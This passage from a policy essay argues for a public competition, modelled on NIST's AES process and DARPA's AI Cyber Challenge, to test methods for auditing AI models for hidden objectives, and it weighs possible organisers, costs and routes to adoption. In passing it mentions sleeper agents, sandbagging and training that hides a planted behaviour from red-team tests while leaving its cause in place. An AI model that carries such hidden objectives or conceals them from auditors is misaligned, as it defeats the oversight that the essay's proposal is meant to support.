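The same thing happened to an older set of targets. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, offered prizes for breaking scaled versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. It numbered each target by how hard it would be to break by brute force, and by the deadline nobody had broken one above number 83. Saarinen has since broken numbers 129, 213, 240, 246 and 252 with a method he found through experiments with AI. Number 252 took just over six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for particular settings, and he says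 it doesn't threaten Classic McEliece, the version in NIST's process. But anyone who took the unclaimed prizes as a sign that these targets were secure would have been proved wrong within about two years.

Surviving public scrutiny is still some evidence of security, as AES shows. AES had a large security margin and a quarter of a century of published analysis, and the new attacks barely reduced that margin. HAWK rested on a new assumption that NIST had singled out for further study, and its designers had pushed it towards maximum efficiency. Ducas now says they went one step too far. An alignment method that survived a first competition would be much more like HAWK, because it would be new and nobody would know how to measure its margin.

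Progress in AI is also worse for an auditing method than for a cipher. Better models give attackers better tools against both, but the auditing method also has to work on those models. When a developer uses the method on a new model, that model may be better at finding the method's weaknesses than any attacker in the competition was.

The organiser could at least repeat the AI attacks whenever a more capable model appeared. At $100,000 each time, with a new leading model every seven weeks, this would cost about $740,000 a year for each approved method, excluding the cost of training any flawed models. The approval could then list which AI models had attacked the method and how much was spent on each attack, and it would lapse if nobody repeated the test with a newer model.

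## Who could run the competition and who would adopt its result

An organiser could run all these tests and still change nothing if developers ignored the winning method. NIST didn't have this problem with AES because it was writing a standard for the US government.

### What gave AES its force

AES is a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). NIST writes these standards and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. According to NIST's *Announcing Approval of FIPS 197 AES*, the secretary made the cipher "compulsory and binding on Federal agencies" for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Agency heads could once waive mandatory standards, but NIST's *FIPS General Information* notes that the federal information security law of 2002 makes no provision for waivers.

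Private companies had no such duty, but they adopted AES widely, as officials had expected from the start, according to NIST. Companies that sold encryption to the government needed it. Two products also have to use the same cipher to exchange encrypted messages, so once many products used AES, other companies had a reason to adopt it. NIST also ran validation schemes for products that claimed to follow the standard, so buyers could check whether they did. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, count these schemes as part of the AES programme.

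Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, quotes a study published by NIST that puts the benefits of AES to the US economy at about $251 billion and NIST's own costs at $127 million. The benefit figure depends on what people would have done without AES, which nobody can observe. The cost figure is probably more reliable, and it is more than twelve times what NIST's AI centre now receives in a year.

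An auditing method would spread less easily than a cipher, because developers don't need to use the same method for their models to work together. A developer might even prefer a weak method, since it would find fewer problems that the developer would have to explain before a release. So a buyer or a regulator would have to insist on a good one.

A federal standard could lead developers to adopt the competition's result if agencies refused to buy any model not audited with an approved method. But NIST develops these standards only when a statute requires them or the government has a compelling cybersecurity need. A sleeper agent in software that an agency buys is arguably a cybersecurity problem. That is harder to argue for every undesired objective a model might have, so NIST might need a new law first.

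### NIST and its AI centre

NIST has run more of the relevant contests than anyone else, including the tests for TrojAI, and its AI centre, CAISI, has access to models that outsiders can't get. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with other developers and completed more than 40 evaluations. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that government evaluators can test models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

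The agreements mainly cover capabilities that matter to national security, and some of the testing takes place in classified settings. The centre might be able to negotiate permission to run the finalists of an auditing competition on a company's newest model. It could hardly give the public access to that model for two years, so the public attack phase would still need open-weight models.

Money is a more immediate problem. The centre gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). It could afford the computing for the illustrative auditing contest, since 48,000 chip-hours at $3 each cost $144,000. But $4 million for AI attacks on forty entries would take 40 per cent of its annual budget, not counting pay for the staff running the contest.

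The centre also has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April 2026 and his replacement resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST is filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

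This matters more for a competition than for ordinary research. NIST earned trust for AES by holding the debate in public and giving reasons for its choices, which a centre that publishes nothing can't do. Congress could help by establishing the centre in law. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would do so and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

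Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, might be better suited to run the competition. It leads the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which is open to organisations and individuals who accept its rules. MeriTalk reports that the programme began in July 2026 with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The division would have to adapt the programme, which tests models on secret data, to test auditing methods on secret models, as TrojAI did for years.

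NIST could also let other organisations do more of the work. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, wrote a 600-question chemistry benchmark with the centre under a joint research agreement, and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. NIST also has a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, one of which will draft early standards for testing AI and pass them to private standards bodies. Any resulting standard would be voluntary unless a law or a contract cited it. The consortium is also a poor model of openness so far, because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

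### The UK institute and the conferences

By the Associated Press's comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, or roughly $80 million a year. It also funds outside alignment research through grants and sponsored the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge, and its researchers ran the sandbagging game.

The institute is a research body and can't order a developer to use anything. But it might not need to, because one country can run a competition and another can adopt the result. NIST chose a Belgian cipher over American ones, and it could in principle base a standard on the winner of a British competition.

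Academic conferences are the easiest place to start, and several have already hosted contests for trojan detectors. But NeurIPS meets once a year, so organisers have to announce a contest, collect entries and rank them within a few months. That leaves little time for researchers to attack the entries, and even the longer first round of NIST's post-quantum process let weak entries through.

Organisers could get around this by collecting auditing methods one year and inviting attacks on them the next. But someone would have to commit to running both contests, and conference organisers are usually researchers with other jobs. A conference also cannot oblige anyone to adopt the winner. A conference contest might be most useful for finding out which rules work before a government spends several years on a larger version.

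### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large AI competition called the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge cut 42 teams to seven at its semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA (2024), each of the seven won $2 million. They then had a year to prepare for the final. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists final prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, plus $1.4 million for putting the systems to use. The awards total $23.9 million, more than two years of CAISI's budget, not counting the cost of running the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models.

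| Possible organiser | Power to require adoption | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISSI | Can write binding standards for federal agencies, within limits | $10 million a year for CAISSI | Unreleased models, under agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Roughly $80 million a year | Some unreleased models in the 2025 challenge |
| Academic conferences | None | Prizes of $50,000 in the 2022 trojan contest | Mostly open-weight models |
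| DARPA | None over private developers | $23.9 million in prizes for one competition | Commercial models, through donated credits |

The best account of how the contest worked is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Many of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others came from two rival teams and the organisers, so they had unusually good access but also some stake in how the contest was portrayed. In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, most of them new variations on old bugs, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer.

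The scoring was meant to reflect how much work a system would save a programmer. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to six for a patch that fixed it, and up to one for correctly judging a warning from another security tool. It could also group its findings about the same flaw into one report, which gained up to seven points if the grouping was right and lost up to seven if it was wrong. Most submissions lost value over time, down to half at the deadline.

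The organisers then reduced a team's points on each challenge according to *r*, the share of its submissions there that were correct. Zhang and colleagues give a reduction of 6 per cent when *r* is 0.5 and 13 per cent when it is 0.4, which fits a multiplier of

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Under this formula, a team that is right nine times out of ten loses almost nothing, while one that is right once in five loses 41 per cent. An auditing competition could penalise false alarms in the same way. This would be gentler than the fixed limit in the illustrative call, but a developer would learn only which entry scored best, not how often its warnings were wrong.

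### What the organisers changed and what the scores measured

The organisers thought AI was improving too quickly for them to perfect the rules in advance, so they used the semifinal to find mistakes in them. The semifinal rules gave a team credit for a patch only if the team had first triggered the flaw itself, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but bad at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found. They also held three unscored practice rounds, and they switched to an existing framework for testing open-source software because fitting systems to each program separately had taken too much engineering. An alignment competition would need a trial of this kind even more, because nobody has written rules for one before.

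DARPA reports that the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final (86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal) and patched 43. Some of the rise was surely due to better systems, but the challenges and rules had also changed and the commercial language models had improved, so it doesn't measure progress in the teams' methods alone. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues now count 25. Programmers could confirm these flaws by reading the code, but the organiser of an alignment competition couldn't confirm unplanted flaws that way.

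The ranking is weak evidence of which techniques were best. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, were competitive early and then nearly stopped scoring. One likely cause is a single program that needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed their systems. The team in sixth place had the second-highest score for triggering flaws, but it lost most of the points it could have earned for those flaws because of a bug in its software for submitting patches.

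Zhang and colleagues also ran some basic techniques on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to make it fail, found 34 of the 63. The researchers conclude that a system that only applied such standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

Reliability matters less to a developer choosing an auditing method than to someone who wants to use a system straight away, because the developer can fix a disk problem but can't easily fix a method that looks for the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording enough about each system to explain its failures later, and entering simple systems built by the organisers for comparison. An auditing competition should do both, and should let entrants rerun a method that crashed, because a crash would otherwise look the same in the results as a missed flaw.

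Automatic tests can also pass bad entries in a contest to remove flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI repair tools. Experts read the patches that passed all the automatic tests and rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others broke something that the tests didn't cover. The patches from the top two teams were better, but 16 to 21 per cent were still wrong. A training technique could similarly stop a model from showing a planted behaviour in the red team's tests while leaving its cause in place, and experts can't read a neural network as they can a patch.

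The AI Cyber Challenge also lacked a public attack phase. Teams never tried to defeat one another's patches, although Zhang and colleagues suggest this for a future contest. The challenge therefore shows that a government can pay for a competition of this size and finish it on time, but not that an attack phase would work.

Another difficulty is that the entries depended on commercial models. About 94 per cent of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, because adapting an open model was expensive and uncertain. If the winning auditor in an alignment competition relied on a closed model, the auditor could change or stop working when the company withdrew that model. Zhang and colleagues propose a separate track for open models, which would address this problem but might reduce performance.

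### Getting people to use the winner

DARPA could not order anyone to install the winning systems, so it gave them away. Four of the seven systems became open source on the day the result was announced, and the other three were to follow. An extra $1.4 million was for teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

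Even free software can be hard to adopt. The systems ran on clusters of cloud machines with a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, but many open-source maintainers need something cheap that runs on one computer. Zhang and colleagues advise organisers to plan for deployment with the eventual users from the start. For an auditing method, these users would include AI developers and the outside firms that audit them.

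Those firms may soon have more work. Illinois will require audits from 2028, California plans a registry of AI auditors, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. No auditing method has yet survived a public competition, so none of these measures can specify one that has. Requiring audits creates demand for auditors whatever methods they use. To create demand for good methods, a regulator would have to publish a list of approved ones, or a registry would have to admit only auditors who used them.

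The accord is the weakest of these sources of demand. President Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, and that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them. Under such an arrangement, a company could choose an auditor whose method rarely finds anything, though a public ranking of methods would at least let outsiders notice.

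Federal policy is voluntary as well. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a scheme in which developers may give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days, and rules out using it for compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would instead require developers to submit powerful models to NSA before release and generally to follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

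This would come closest to the legal force of AES, but the bill is still in committee, and the reviews would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, not hidden objectives. During the AES competition, NIST worried that NSA would report a weakness it couldn't explain in public, and a developer whose model failed a classified test would be in a similar position. However, the Commerce Department, whose secretary made AES binding, would write the regulations. If Congress extended the reviews to alignment, the department could require a method that had won an open competition.

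Timing would be awkward in any case. If an organiser announced a competition in January 2027 and kept to the AES timetable, entries would arrive in mid-2028 and the winner would be chosen in October 2030. Auditors working under the Illinois law would have had to pick their methods well before then and might not want to change. The organiser could publish results after each round, so that auditors could at least drop the methods that attackers had broken.
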